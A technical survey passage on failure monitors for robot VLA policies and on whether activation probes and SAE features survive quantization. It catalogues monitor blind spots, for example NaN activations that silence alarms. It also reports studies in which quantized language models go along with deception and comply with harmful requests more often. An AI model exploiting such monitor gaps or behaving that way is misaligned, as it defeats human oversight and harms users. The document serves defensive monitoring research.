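A camera that delivers 30 frames a second gives a policy 33 ms per frame. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run π0, a widely used VLA with about 3 billion parameters, within that time. On an RTX 4090 with two camera views, a plain PyTorch version took 106.5 ms and the official code took 53.7 ms. Ma, Zhou and colleagues reduced the time to 27.3 ms, mainly by recording the run as a CUDA graph, removing redundant computation and fusing operations. A gripper controlled by their version caught a falling pen in all ten trials, with a reaction time of under 200 ms.

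About 6 ms per frame remains for everything else, including a monitor. With three views, the policy takes 36.8 ms, which leaves no time. Even a policy that needs 34 ms has to skip a frame now and then, and if the important event falls on a skipped frame, the robot reacts a whole frame later.

The optimisations also restrict what a monitor can read. The part of π0 that generates movements doesn't need the final output of the language model's last layer, so Ma and colleagues skip most of that layer and save about 0.7 ms. A probe on that output would need the skipped computation, which would add that time back. As on a server, an ordinary Python hook would not run while the CUDA graph replays.

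### Monitors that read features

SAFE takes activations from the policy's final layer, just before the policy converts them into movements, and combines them into one vector e_t for each time step. In the version called SAFE-MLP, a small network g scores each step separately, and the monitor adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where σ converts each score to a value between 0 and 1. SAFE-LSTM uses a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next:

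s_t = σ(LSTM(e_1, …, e_t)).

Both versions learn from successful and failed episodes. On simulated tasks that were not in the training data, SAFE-MLP reached an average AUROC of 0.78. The best of the simpler methods, which measures the distance to stored features, reached 0.74. Gu and colleagues report an added time of less than 1 ms on an RTX 3090.

SAFE's training labels are crude, because the developers record only whether an episode failed. Every step of a failed episode therefore counts as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, keep the same labels but change the training objective. For each pair of a failed and a successful episode, the penalty is

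max(0, m − highest score in the failed episode + highest score in the successful one).

The penalty disappears once the failed episode's highest score exceeds the successful episode's highest score by the margin m, so the network can still give low scores to the normal part of a failed episode. A second penalty trains the network to give higher scores, on average, after the score's sharpest rise than before it.

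The progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues, introduced earlier, compares its estimate of the fraction of the task remaining with the schedule of an average success. If successful episodes last μ steps on average and z_t is the activation at step t, the score is

s_t = (w·z_t + b) − (1 − t/μ).

Suppose a task normally takes 20 seconds, so half of it should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80 percent remains, the score is 0.3. A robot that is ahead of schedule gets a negative score and does not trigger an alarm.

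Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine a feature monitor with an action monitor. The feature monitor computes a squared Mahalanobis distance for each position k in the action chunk and keeps the largest:

max over k of (f_k − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (f_k − μ_k).

Here f_k is the last-layer feature at position k, and μ_k and Σ_k are the mean and covariance of that feature in the training data. Many VLAs generate each chunk by refining random noise, so the features vary even when the images do not. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compute the monitored features from one fixed noise sample. This takes an extra pass, which can run in parallel with the policy.

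### Monitors that read only the actions

ActProbe relies on the overlap between action chunks. If the robot executes only s of a chunk's H actions before switching to the next chunk, the two chunks both cover H − s future steps. If the robot is following a stable plan, the two predictions should agree. ActProbe measures their disagreement as

TCE = (1 / ((H − s)D)) Σ ‖a_old − a_new‖²,

where D is the number of values in each action and the sum runs over the shared steps. It also measures the size of the new chunk,

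ACM = √(Σ ‖a‖²),

because oversized corrections often precede a failure. A recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters converts these two numbers, the time elapsed and an encoding of the written instruction into a failure probability.

The action monitor in VLA-FAIL uses the same overlap without a trained network. It divides the disagreement by the speed of the planned motion, since a one-centimetre mismatch matters more when the arm is moving slowly and precisely. It then smooths the result over many chunks, because a robot sometimes has good reason to change its plan.

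An action monitor works with closed-source policies and needs no access to the inside of a CUDA graph, since the robot's software already receives the actions. But the overlap method compares chunks where they overlap, so it doesn't work if the robot finishes each chunk before requesting another.

### A separate model that watches the camera

Robometer is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on videos of successful and failed robot tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave it ten frames at a time and used its estimate of progress, p_t. They ran it on successful episodes to obtain an expected curve p̄_t, so the monitor's score is in effect

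s_t = p̄_t − p_t.

Park and colleagues tested a simpler monitor that asked the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B at each step whether the robot was failing. A single "yes" classified the episode as a failure. The monitor's balanced accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek (balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on failed episodes and the accuracy on successful ones). The single-"yes" rule may explain part of the gap, because it makes false alarms more likely as an episode gets longer.

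The published times per check differ by a factor of about 90,000:

| Monitor | Input | Time per check | Hardware |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Progress probe | Features | 0.026 ms | RTX A6000 |
| SAFE-MLP | Features | 0.12 ms | RTX A6000 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Features | 0.18 ms | RTX A6000 |
| Hide-and-Seek | Features | about 1 ms | RTX A6000 |
| VLA-FAIL on π0.5 | Features and actions | 1 ms | RTX 5090 |
| VLA-FAIL on X-VLA | Features and actions | 3 ms | RTX 5090 |
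| ActProbe | Actions | about 3 ms | not stated |
| Robometer | Camera images | 550 ms | RTX A6000 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Camera images | 2,343 ms | RTX A6000 |

The VLA-FAIL figures are increases in total run time, from 77 to 78 ms for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 ms for X-VLA, a smaller VLA. ActProbe takes longer than most of the feature monitors, although its input is tiny. Its network has 24,000 parameters and needs almost no arithmetic, so nearly all of its 3 ms must be software overhead, which a better implementation could probably reduce.

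If these times held on the RTX 4090, every monitor except the two vision-language models would fit in the 6 ms that the fast version of π0 leaves free. ActProbe would use half of that time, and the progress probe would use less than half a percent.

### How the progress probe compares with the others

Bhardwaj and colleagues published the broadest comparison. They tested monitors on 600 simulated episodes of π0.5 across six tasks, and half of the episodes were failures. On whole episodes, SAFE-MLP had the highest AUROC at 0.930, followed by SAFE-LSTM (0.923), a version of Robometer fine-tuned on the same tasks (0.922) and the progress probe (0.909). Without fine-tuning, Robometer reached 0.779. The three monitors that outscored the progress probe had all learned from failed episodes, which the probe doesn't need.

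The probe did less well at judging individual frames. When the monitors had to separate frames before a failure from those after it, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.788, while SAFE-MLP reached 0.894. Even a monitor that only detected unusual camera images scored higher than the probe, at 0.857.

The scores for whole episodes may also overstate the probe's performance, because its formula includes elapsed time. Suppose the average success takes 20 seconds and failed episodes run until a time limit of 40 seconds. A useless probe that always estimated 0.5 would score 0.5 at 20 seconds and 1.5 at 40 seconds. The researchers take the highest score in each episode, so this probe would separate failures from successes by length alone. SAFE-MLP's running sum also grows with time, and ActProbe takes elapsed time as an input. None of these comparisons includes a plain timer, so it is unclear how much of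 the performance a timer could match.

The clock is unlikely to explain everything, because the content of the activations also matters. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained progress probes on the activations of other models too and used them with the same schedule. In this test, the AUROC was 0.93 with activations from π0.5, 0.88 with those from PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built, and 0.61 with those from the original Robometer. PaliGemma therefore provides most of the useful signal, although it has had no robot training. A designer could in principle run PaliGemma separately instead of reading the policy's own features, but this would add a second run. In the fast version of π0, the parts that come from PaliGemma take about 17 ms on an RTX 4090, nearly three times the spare time.

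The test on a real Franka arm covered six tasks, such as stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans, with ten successes and ten failures each. The averages in the paper's results table don't match the figures for the individual tasks, and correcting them changes the monitors' ranking. The table below gives AUROC on individual frames. Besides the monitors already described, it includes logpZO and RND-OE, which measure how unusual the features or the camera images are, and ACE, which samples several actions and measures how widely they spread.

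| Monitor | Input | Printed average | Recomputed average | Average on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| logpZO | Features | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Progress probe | Features | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Camera images | 0.75 | 0.70 | not tested |
| Robometer, original | Camera images | 0.70 | 0.66 | not tested |
| RND-OE | Camera images | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Features | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
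| ACE | Actions | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SAFE-MLP | Features | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

On the recomputed averages, logpZO ranks first and the progress probe second. The probe's rank depends on the coffee-pouring task, where its printed AUROC is 0.26, far below chance. This may be a misprint for 0.62, which would give exactly the printed average of 0.78 and put the probe first. The correction to SAFE-MLP's average is larger and has no such explanation. It moves SAFE-MLP from third place to last in this table.

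The averages for held-out tasks do match the individual figures. For these, the researchers trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three, in all 20 combinations. The progress probe led with 0.81, well ahead of logpZO at 0.69. The exact values are uncertain with only 20 episodes per task, but this is the best evidence that the probe works on a real robot.

### Whether feature monitors fail on new tasks

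The case against reading features is based on how monitors perform on tasks they were not trained on. Huang and colleagues tested ActProbe and SAFE on four combinations of policy and simulator, using only the first quarter of each episode. SAFE-MLP's average AUROC fell from 0.77 on familiar tasks to 0.65 on new ones, while ActProbe's fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. A simple measure of disagreement between chunks, which needs no trained network, also beat SAFE-MLP on new tasks, by 0.68 to 0.64, in the three combinations where it applied.

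However, ActProbe's advantage also depends on the written instruction. In a test with the policy GR00T on five categories of household task, ActProbe averaged an AUROC of 0.77 with the instruction and 0.67 without it, compared with 0.66 for SAFE-MLP. When the researchers supplied an instruction from a different category, ActProbe's AUROC on coffee-making tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.40.

The real-robot test of ActProbe is weak evidence that the monitor is useful. Huang and colleagues recorded 24 attempts by a humanoid robot to pick up a pear or a milk carton, then replayed the recordings through each monitor. ActProbe, trained only on simulated episodes of a different robot, gave the right verdict in 11 cases, SAFE-MLP in five and the simple disagreement measure in one. But either a monitor that always raised an alarm or one that never did would have been right in at least 12.

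Other results suggest that the problem comes more from what developers train the monitor to detect than from the features it reads. In the simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, logpZO's AUROC dropped from 0.904 to 0.634 on new tasks, and the AUROC of a similar monitor that reads camera images dropped from 0.881 to 0.667. Both monitors flag anything unusual, and a new task looks unusual. The progress probe read the same features as logpZO, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.909 to 0.900.

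Experiments by Park and colleagues support the same conclusion. Hide-and-Seek and SAFE-LSTM both run a recurrent network on internal features, but with different training objectives. On new tasks, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy was 0.83 with the policy OpenVLA and 0.89 with π0, while SAFE-LSTM's was 0.69 and 0.61. On new tasks in two settings with a real xArm 6 robot running π0.5, Hide-and-Seek reached 0.91 and 0.97, while SAFE-MLP reached 0.80 and 0.88. Reading internal features doesn't guarantee success on new tasks, though. On a harder simulated benchmark, Hide-and-Seek fell from 0.86 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones. None of these studies compares ActProbe with either of the two feature monitors that did best on new tasks, Hide-and-Seek and the progress probe.

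The tests of VLA-FAIL compare monitoring a policy's internal features with monitoring its actions on the same episodes. Seligmann and colleagues ran two policies on six real-world tasks, with about 80 episodes for each policy-task pair. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect monitor. Averaged over the twelve pairs, this area was 0.89 for the action monitor, 0.82 for the feature monitor and 0.86 for a combined monitor. The combined monitor did slightly better on a measure that also rewards early alarms.

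The feature monitor's performance depended heavily on the policy. In simulation, with thresholds set from successful episodes, it caught all of X-VLA's failures but only 20 to 44 percent of π0.5's, depending on the task set. The action monitor caught 58 to 93 percent of π0.5's failures.

The two signals also help detect different failures. Jerky, erratic motion shows up in the actions. A robot that keeps repeating the same failed movement may produce consistent actions, but its features often move away from the training data. Both monitors can miss a robot that smoothly stops or carries out the wrong instruction. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model for these cases. Because that model takes half a second, it would be better suited to them than to checking for slips.

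### The wait for evidence is longer than the computation

In the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the fastest monitor did not raise the earliest alarms. The table shows what share of failures each monitor had caught by different points in the episode and when it raised the alarm on average, with the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms.

| Monitor | 25% of episode | 50% | 75% | End | Average alarm |
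|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 0.60 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 0.75 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 0.53 |
| Robometer, original | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% | 0.56 |

SAFE-LSTM takes about 0.15 ms longer per check than the progress probe. In a 20-second episode, its average alarm would come 1.4 seconds earlier, which is about 9,000 times the extra computing time per check.

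The fine-tuned Robometer, a slow external model, would raise its alarm at about 12 seconds on average, the same as the progress probe, although each check takes about 20,000 times as long. The alarm would come at 11.2 seconds before counting computation, which adds 0.55 seconds. If Robometer starts a new check only after finishing the last one, waiting for the next check adds about 0.28 seconds on average. The comparison is rough because the monitors caught different failures, and it assumes that Robometer has a GPU to itself. On a robot with a single accelerator, it would take computing time from the policy. A half-second check would also be far too slow for tasks like catching a falling pen.

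Much of the delay in detecting a failure comes from how often the policy runs and how the monitor smooths its score. A monitor of features or actions gets new information only when the policy runs. If the robot executes five actions of 50 ms each between runs, the monitor can't detect a slip that happens just after a run for almost 250 ms. Smoothing adds to this delay. VLA-FAIL's action monitor gives 90 percent of the weight to its previous score and 10 percent to the new measurement. After a sudden, lasting change, the score needs seven runs to cover half the distance to its new level, because 1 − 0.9⁷ is 0.52. At one run every 250 ms, that takes 1.75 seconds, compared with 1 to 3 ms for computation.

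On workstation GPUs, computing time is a reason to avoid running a large external model on the policy's own processor, but it hardly helps in choosing between monitoring features and monitoring actions. That choice depends more on whether the designer can access the features, which failures matter most and how early each signal appears.

### What a test on a robot's own computer would have to measure

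The timings that name their hardware all come from workstation or consumer GPUs. A progress probe's arithmetic should still take little time on a robot's computer. For two camera views, π0 processes 512 image tokens of 2,048 numbers each. Averaging them at 16 bits requires reading 2.1 megabytes, which takes 0.02 ms at the memory bandwidth of a Jetson Orin NX. The time to launch the operations and competition for memory are harder to predict, and a policy like CT-VAM has no spare time on that computer.

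A useful test would run the policy, in the optimised form the robot will use, on the same computer as the monitor and the robot's other software. It would record how much the monitor slows the policy and how often a chunk arrives late, including the slowest runs over several hours. The robot would have to act on the alarms during the test, because replaying recorded episodes, as in the humanoid test, can't show how a delay changes the robot's movements or whether the robot could have stopped in time.

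A test should measure the time from the start of the failure until the robot reaches a safe state. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured from the start of the episode, although they had marked the start of each failure by hand. Park and colleagues had a language model mark when failures started in video, and found that Hide-and-Seek's alarms came close to those times. A robot test would need more precise marks, for instance from a force sensor that detects when an object leaves the gripper.

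A test should compare feature, action and camera monitors, and a plain timer, on the same episodes at the same false alarm rate. It should report slips, freezes and wrong-object errors separately, since the monitors differ in which failures they miss. It would also need more failures than most of these studies recorded on real robots. With the 60 failures in the Franka test, a measured detection rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With ten failures of one kind, the margin is about 30 points.

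## Whether a monitor survives quantization and rounding

Developers usually train a monitor on a workstation, using activations from a model that computes with 16-bit numbers. A robot or car often runs a quantized copy of that model. The copy computes slightly different activations for the same input, but the monitor still uses the weights and threshold fitted to the original.

Four kinds of change can alter the monitor's score, and a deployment may combine them:

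- Quantized weights: the software stores the model's weights in 8 or 4 bits. It usually converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the activations keep their format but come out slightly different.
- Quantized activations: the hardware also rounds the numbers that pass between layers, as accelerators built for integer arithmetic require.
- A quantized monitor: the probe or SAE has rounded weights of its own.
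- Ordinary rounding: all weights stay the same, but a GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and each order gives a slightly different sum.

### How far an error moves the score

If the activation changes from x to x + δ, a linear probe's score s = w·x + b becomes

w·(x + δ) + b = s + w·δ.

The verdict changes only if w·δ moves the score across the threshold τ, so an error can affect only cases whose original score was within |w·δ| of τ.

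The shift depends on the direction of the error as well as its length. It is largest, at ‖w‖ ‖δ‖, when the error points along w. If the error points in a random direction in d dimensions, most of it misses w, and the typical shift is only

‖w‖ ‖δ‖ / √d.

Suppose w has length 1, the activation has 4,096 entries and length 100, and the error δ is 1 percent of the activation's length, so δ has length 1. The square root of 4,096 is 64, so a random error typically moves the score by 1/64, or about 0.016, while an error aligned with w moves it by 1. An activation of this length that is unrelated to w typically contributes about 100/64, or 1.6, to the score.

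The share of verdicts that change is roughly the density of scores at the threshold times the average size of the shift. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.6 and the threshold is at the mean, the random error changes about 0.3 percent of verdicts. The aligned error changes 24 percent if it shifts every score in the same direction.

Quantization can produce aligned errors because the software rounds each weight once, so the same rounding error affects every input. The part of δ that is the same for all inputs adds a constant to every score. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calls this translation and notes that AUROC cannot detect it because the order of the scores stays the same. In a test with artificial data, translation left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the original threshold from 73.5 to 55 percent, close to guessing. Moving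 the threshold recovered 91 percent of the accuracy lost to a large translation.

Varshney also simulated attenuation, in which the signal shrinks relative to the noise. AUROC fell by up to 0.13, and moving the threshold recovered only 17 to 37 percent of the lost accuracy. Because the data were artificial, these simulations show what each failure looks like but not how often quantization causes it.

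### Ordinary rounding

Even without quantization, a 1 percent error is realistic. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in three number formats with batches of 4, 8 and 16 inputs. Most runs used an L4 GPU, but the two 8B models needed an A100 for 32-bit numbers. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size shifted Llama's activations at the end of the prompt by a median of 1.3 percent. The shift was about eight times smaller in fp16, the other 16-bit format, which keeps three more bits of precision. Khatri works for Wrynx, the publisher of *Undercurrent*.

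Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise positive film reviews and spam messages. When a probe read the last token of the prompt, 0.076 percent of its verdicts differed between two runs. When the batch size changed in bf16, 0.14 percent differed. This is about half the 0.3 percent estimated above, probably because a trained probe produces fewer scores near the threshold. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

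The probe's verdicts become less stable once the model starts writing. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can decide between them, and the rest of the answer can then change too. In bf16, a different batch size changed the first token in 2.1 percent of cases, and by the twentieth token the two runs differed in 25 percent. Across all the configurations Khatri compared, the probe's verdict at the twentieth token changed in 12.9 percent of cases where the text had diverged and 0.15 percent of cases where it hadn't. Accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average, because the changes in verdict largely cancelled out.

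Whether a changed verdict is a mistake depends on the monitor's task. In Khatri's tests, the correct label depended only on the prompt, so a different continuation should not have changed the verdict. A monitor that checks the answer would be classifying different text, so both verdicts could be right. Either way, an operator may not be able to reproduce an alarm by resending the same prompt to a busy server. Saving the generated tokens and running them through the model in 32-bit arithmetic makes the check much easier to repeat.

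A robot that runs one policy for itself has a constant batch size, so this source of variation mostly disappears. Khatri's results may still be optimistic for safety monitors, because the tasks were easy, the batches were small, and a monitor that has to find rare cases at a low false alarm rate may have more scores close to its threshold.

One configuration, Gemma-3-4B in fp16, failed completely because the model's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number fp16 can represent. At three of the four layers Khatri recorded, every activation became NaN ("not a number"). A probe that reads NaN also outputs NaN, and under standard floating-point rules the test "score > τ" is then always false. A monitor built this way would never raise an alarm, so it needs a separate check that its input is finite.

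### Frozen probes on quantized models

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the most direct test of quantization. Duan trained linear probes on 16-bit versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among harmless ones that resemble them. Duan then ran the same probes, without retraining them, on altered versions of both models.

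Some quantized versions used NF4, a 4-bit format with levels spaced to suit the usual distribution of weights. Others used GPTQ or AWQ, which use sample data to limit the damage from rounding the weights, typically to 4 bits. The rest used W8A8, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. For comparison, Duan fine-tuned the models with LoRA and with QLoRA, which trains the added weights on top of an NF4 model.

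| Change to the model | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Tests losing 0.05 or more | Tests ending below 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| INT8 or NF4 weights | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ weights | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Only 16 of the 840 tests on quantized models lost 0.05 or more. Duan attributes this to the fact that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. If a monitor gets worse after a team quantizes and fine-tunes a model in one step, fine-tuning is therefore the first thing to suspect.

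These results are encouraging, but AUROC would not change if quantization shifted every score by the same amount. Duan also measured detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1 and 5 percent, but reports them for quantized and fine-tuned models combined, so it is unclear how a threshold chosen before quantization performs afterwards. GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 were available only for Qwen2.5-7B.

Measurements also suggest that quantizing weights to 8 bits changes the directions themselves only slightly, and quantizing to 4 bits changes them somewhat more. Steering methods often add a vector that is the difference between the average activations of two classes. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) compared such vectors before and after quantization and found cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 for 8-bit weights (INT8) and 0.945 to 0.990 for 4-bit weights (NF4), where 1 means the directions are identical.

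Such figures need a baseline, because two estimates of the same direction differ even when they come from the same model. If a developer splits a sample in half and estimates the direction from each half, the expected cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

Here n is the number of examples per class, d is the width of the activation, and ρ is the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations of a single entry. Varshney applied this formula to the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, estimated from 89 prompts per class, and got 0.982. The similarity between the original and quantized directions was 0.9999 at INT8 and 0.965 at INT4. The test therefore detected no movement at INT8, but at INT4 the direction had rotated about 15 degrees, more than sampling noise explains.

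After a 15-degree rotation, a probe that keeps its old direction still captures cos 15°, or about 97 percent, of the new distance between the class averages. This fits the small losses in Duan's test, although Varshney only simulated the quantization.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in Llama-3.1-8B on an A100. The separation fell from 5.67 standard deviations at 16 bits to 5.42 at INT4, a 4.4 percent drop and the largest change among three concepts. The exact percentage means little, because the test used only 16 pairs of prompts and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 16-bit model runs from 4.0 to 10.3. The result suggests that a quantized model still separates the two kinds of prompt. But Messenger computed a new direction for each model, so the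 result doesn't show whether a probe trained before quantization would still work.

Steering tests more directly whether directions found before quantization still work afterward. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) fitted a steering method to reduce toxic text in full-precision versions of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, then applied it to NF4 versions. The transferred method never left significantly more toxicity than the same method refitted on the quantized model, although the uncertainty allows for a modest difference.

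### Why single SAE features may be more fragile

Quantization appears to damage SAE features much more than probes. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, kept an SAE fixed and compared each feature's values on the same tokens before and after quantizing the language model's weights. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation between the two sets of values exceeded 0.9. The analysis included only features active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens.

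The table also gives the change in perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Pythia-70M: perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
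| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Duan concludes that perplexity can hide damage to features, since Gemma's perplexity improved at 7 bits while nearly a fifth of its features failed the test. Pythia's perplexity got worse at every step, and Gemma's improvement looks doubtful because its perplexity was high even before quantization, at 459 in the main test and 46 in a second test with longer passages. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports 7.9 for the unquantized Qwen3-4B on the same collection of text. Duan's set-up may have kept Gemma from working normally, for example by omitting the start-of-text token.

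The 4-bit results are also weak evidence about the 4-bit models people use. Duan simulated the simplest method, which rounds each weight to the nearest level. Few developers would deploy a model whose perplexity had risen by 46 percent, let alone 371 percent, and methods such as GPTQ and AWQ are designed to avoid such increases. The 6-bit results are more informative because Gemma's perplexity rose by only 4 percent. About half of its features still failed to survive.

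The share of features that survive depends heavily on the correlation cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, it would be 80 percent with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44 percent with a cutoff of 0.95. Most features that failed at 6 bits became noisier but kept their signal. No Gemma features and only 1 percent of Pythia's fell below a correlation of 0.5.

Part of the gap between probes and features comes from these different measures. Suppose a probe separates two equally common classes by four standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If added noise lowered the correlation between its old and new scores to 0.9, its AUROC would fall only to about 0.973. The probe would barely pass the survival test for SAE features, but its AUROC loss of 0.025 would be half of what Duan counted as a large drop for probes.

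There are also reasons to expect a real difference between probes and SAE features. A developer trains a probe to separate two classes, so its direction tends to have a strong signal, while many of an SAE's thousands of features respond weakly. At 6 bits, 92 percent of the Gemma features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5 percent in the bottom quarter. Rare features were not more fragile than common ones once Duan accounted for signal strength.

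An SAE may also split one concept across several features. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found this in *Structuring Sparsity*, on artificial data where each concept varied along several dimensions. A small change in the activation, such as one caused by quantization, could then move the signal from one feature to another, and a monitor that tracks only one of them would miss it. The paper did not test quantization, so this is a guess.

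An engineer who builds a monitor from a few SAE features can check each one on the quantized model. The rules that Zhang and colleagues tested use only 15 features, so whether those 15 still work matters more than the survival rate of the whole dictionary. A high correlation between a feature's values before and after quantization isn't enough, because halving all the quantized values would leave the correlation unchanged but make the monitor's threshold too high.

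### When the hardware rounds the activations too

Quantized activations can cause a different kind of error, because rounding turns small values into zero. In the usual 4-bit scheme, the largest entry of an activation sets the distance between levels at

step = max|x_j| / 7,

and every entry smaller than half a step becomes zero. One very large entry can therefore erase many others. Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe this risk with the crest factor C, the largest entry divided by the root-mean-square (RMS) of all entries. An entry disappears if it is smaller than C/14 times the RMS.

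In the models they tested, C ranged from 7 to 47. At C = 28, every entry smaller than twice the RMS becomes zero, which is at least three quarters of them. The score of a linear probe then shifts by

w·δ = −Σ w_j x_j,

where the sum runs over the erased entries. The probe loses everything those entries contributed, so the estimate for random errors no longer applies.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured how the erased values affect the model's performance, though they did not test probes. In models without a correction for large entries, erasing the small values alone damaged recall of information from the prompt as much as the full quantization did. Random noise of the same size damaged recall far less. Perplexity also understated the harm. With 4-bit activations and the best settings, it rose by 6 to 16 percent, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10 to 23 percent.

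The standard correction is to multiply the activation by a Hadamard matrix H before rounding. This rotation spreads the large entries over the whole activation, which lowers C to between 3.5 and 3.9. Only entries below about a quarter of the RMS then round to zero.

The rotation can also break a monitor. If a deployment keeps activations in rotated form between layers, a probe trained on the original form reads meaningless input. The repair is simple for a linear probe, because a rotation preserves dot products:

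(Hw)·(Hx) = w·x.

The engineer can therefore rotate the probe's weights once, before deployment. Monitors based on ranges or on-off patterns check each neuron separately, so they need the activation in its original form.

With 8 bits, an entry rounds to zero only if it is smaller than C/254 times the RMS, which is 0.19 times the RMS even at C = 47. This may help explain why W8A8 did so little harm in Duan's test of probes.

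### Rounding the monitor's own weights

If rounding changes a probe's weights from w to w + ε, the score moves by ε·x. If the largest of the 4,096 weights in the earlier example is four times the typical one, rounding to 8 bits shifts the score by about 0.014, roughly 1 percent of the typical contribution of 1.6, and rounding to 4 bits shifts it by about 0.26, or 16 percent. A few very large entries in the activation could make the shift larger, because each multiplies the error in its own weight.

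There is little reason to accept this error for a linear probe, because storing its weights in 8 bits instead of 16 saves only about 4 kilobytes. The benefit is larger for the 75.5-megabyte SAE encoder described earlier, where halving the size would save at least 0.37 ms per token on a Jetson Orin NX. If the accelerator handles only integers, the designer may have to quantize the monitor regardless of the savings. No published test appears to measure how accurate an activation monitor remains when its own weights are quantized.

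### A working monitor on a less safe model

Quantization can change how the model behaves even if the monitor still works. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared 16-bit and quantized versions of Qwen3-4B on an A100, with 300 prompts per test. At INT4, the share of prompts on which the model went along with deception rose from 42.7 to 53.7 percent. Its score for following explicit instructions fell only from 83.3 to 82.3 percent, so a general test of usefulness might not have revealed the problem.

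Compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from 14.7 to 19.0 percent at INT4, but with only 300 prompts, a difference of that size could be chance. Compliance fell slightly with INT8 and AWQ. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B complied with 78 percent of such requests at INT4, up from 57 percent. That increase is hard to interpret because 42 percent of the model's INT4 answers were too repetitive to be coherent.

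*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports larger losses, with the refusal rate falling by about 12 to 68 percentage points in seven of 11 models quantized with AWQ or GPTQ. The largest drop was in a version of Llama-3.2-1B whose score on a standard measure of text quality had improved.

A model that complies with more harmful requests may still recognise them as harmful. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases: the model recognises the danger and refuses, recognises it but complies, or no longer recognises it. Because the last two can't be told apart from the answer's text, they examine the model's internal state just before it starts to answer. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) similarly found that quantized models still represented internally which statements were true, even when deceptive prompts led them to give false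 answers.

If the model still represents a request as harmful but complies, a probe on the prompt can still raise an alarm, but the system loses the protection of the model's refusals. For example, if a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and a probe catches 80 percent of the rest, 2 harmful answers get through per 100 harmful requests. If quantization lowers the refusal rate to 30 percent and the probe still catches 80 percent of the rest, 14 get through.

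Duan's frozen probes measure only whether the model recognizes unsafe prompts. The labels separating unsafe prompts from harmless lookalikes came from the dataset and did not depend on whether the quantized model refused, so a stable AUROC on this task doesn't show that the model still refuses.

Monitors that predict the model's own failures depend more directly on its behaviour. *SAFE* trained its monitor on successful and failed episodes of a particular robot policy. A quantized policy may fail in new ways, so its developers need to record new episodes even if the activations have hardly changed.

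### Recalibrating after quantization

An engineer can check and repair a monitor in the following order:

1. Check the capture. The activations must be finite, come from the same point in the model as before and have the same rotation.
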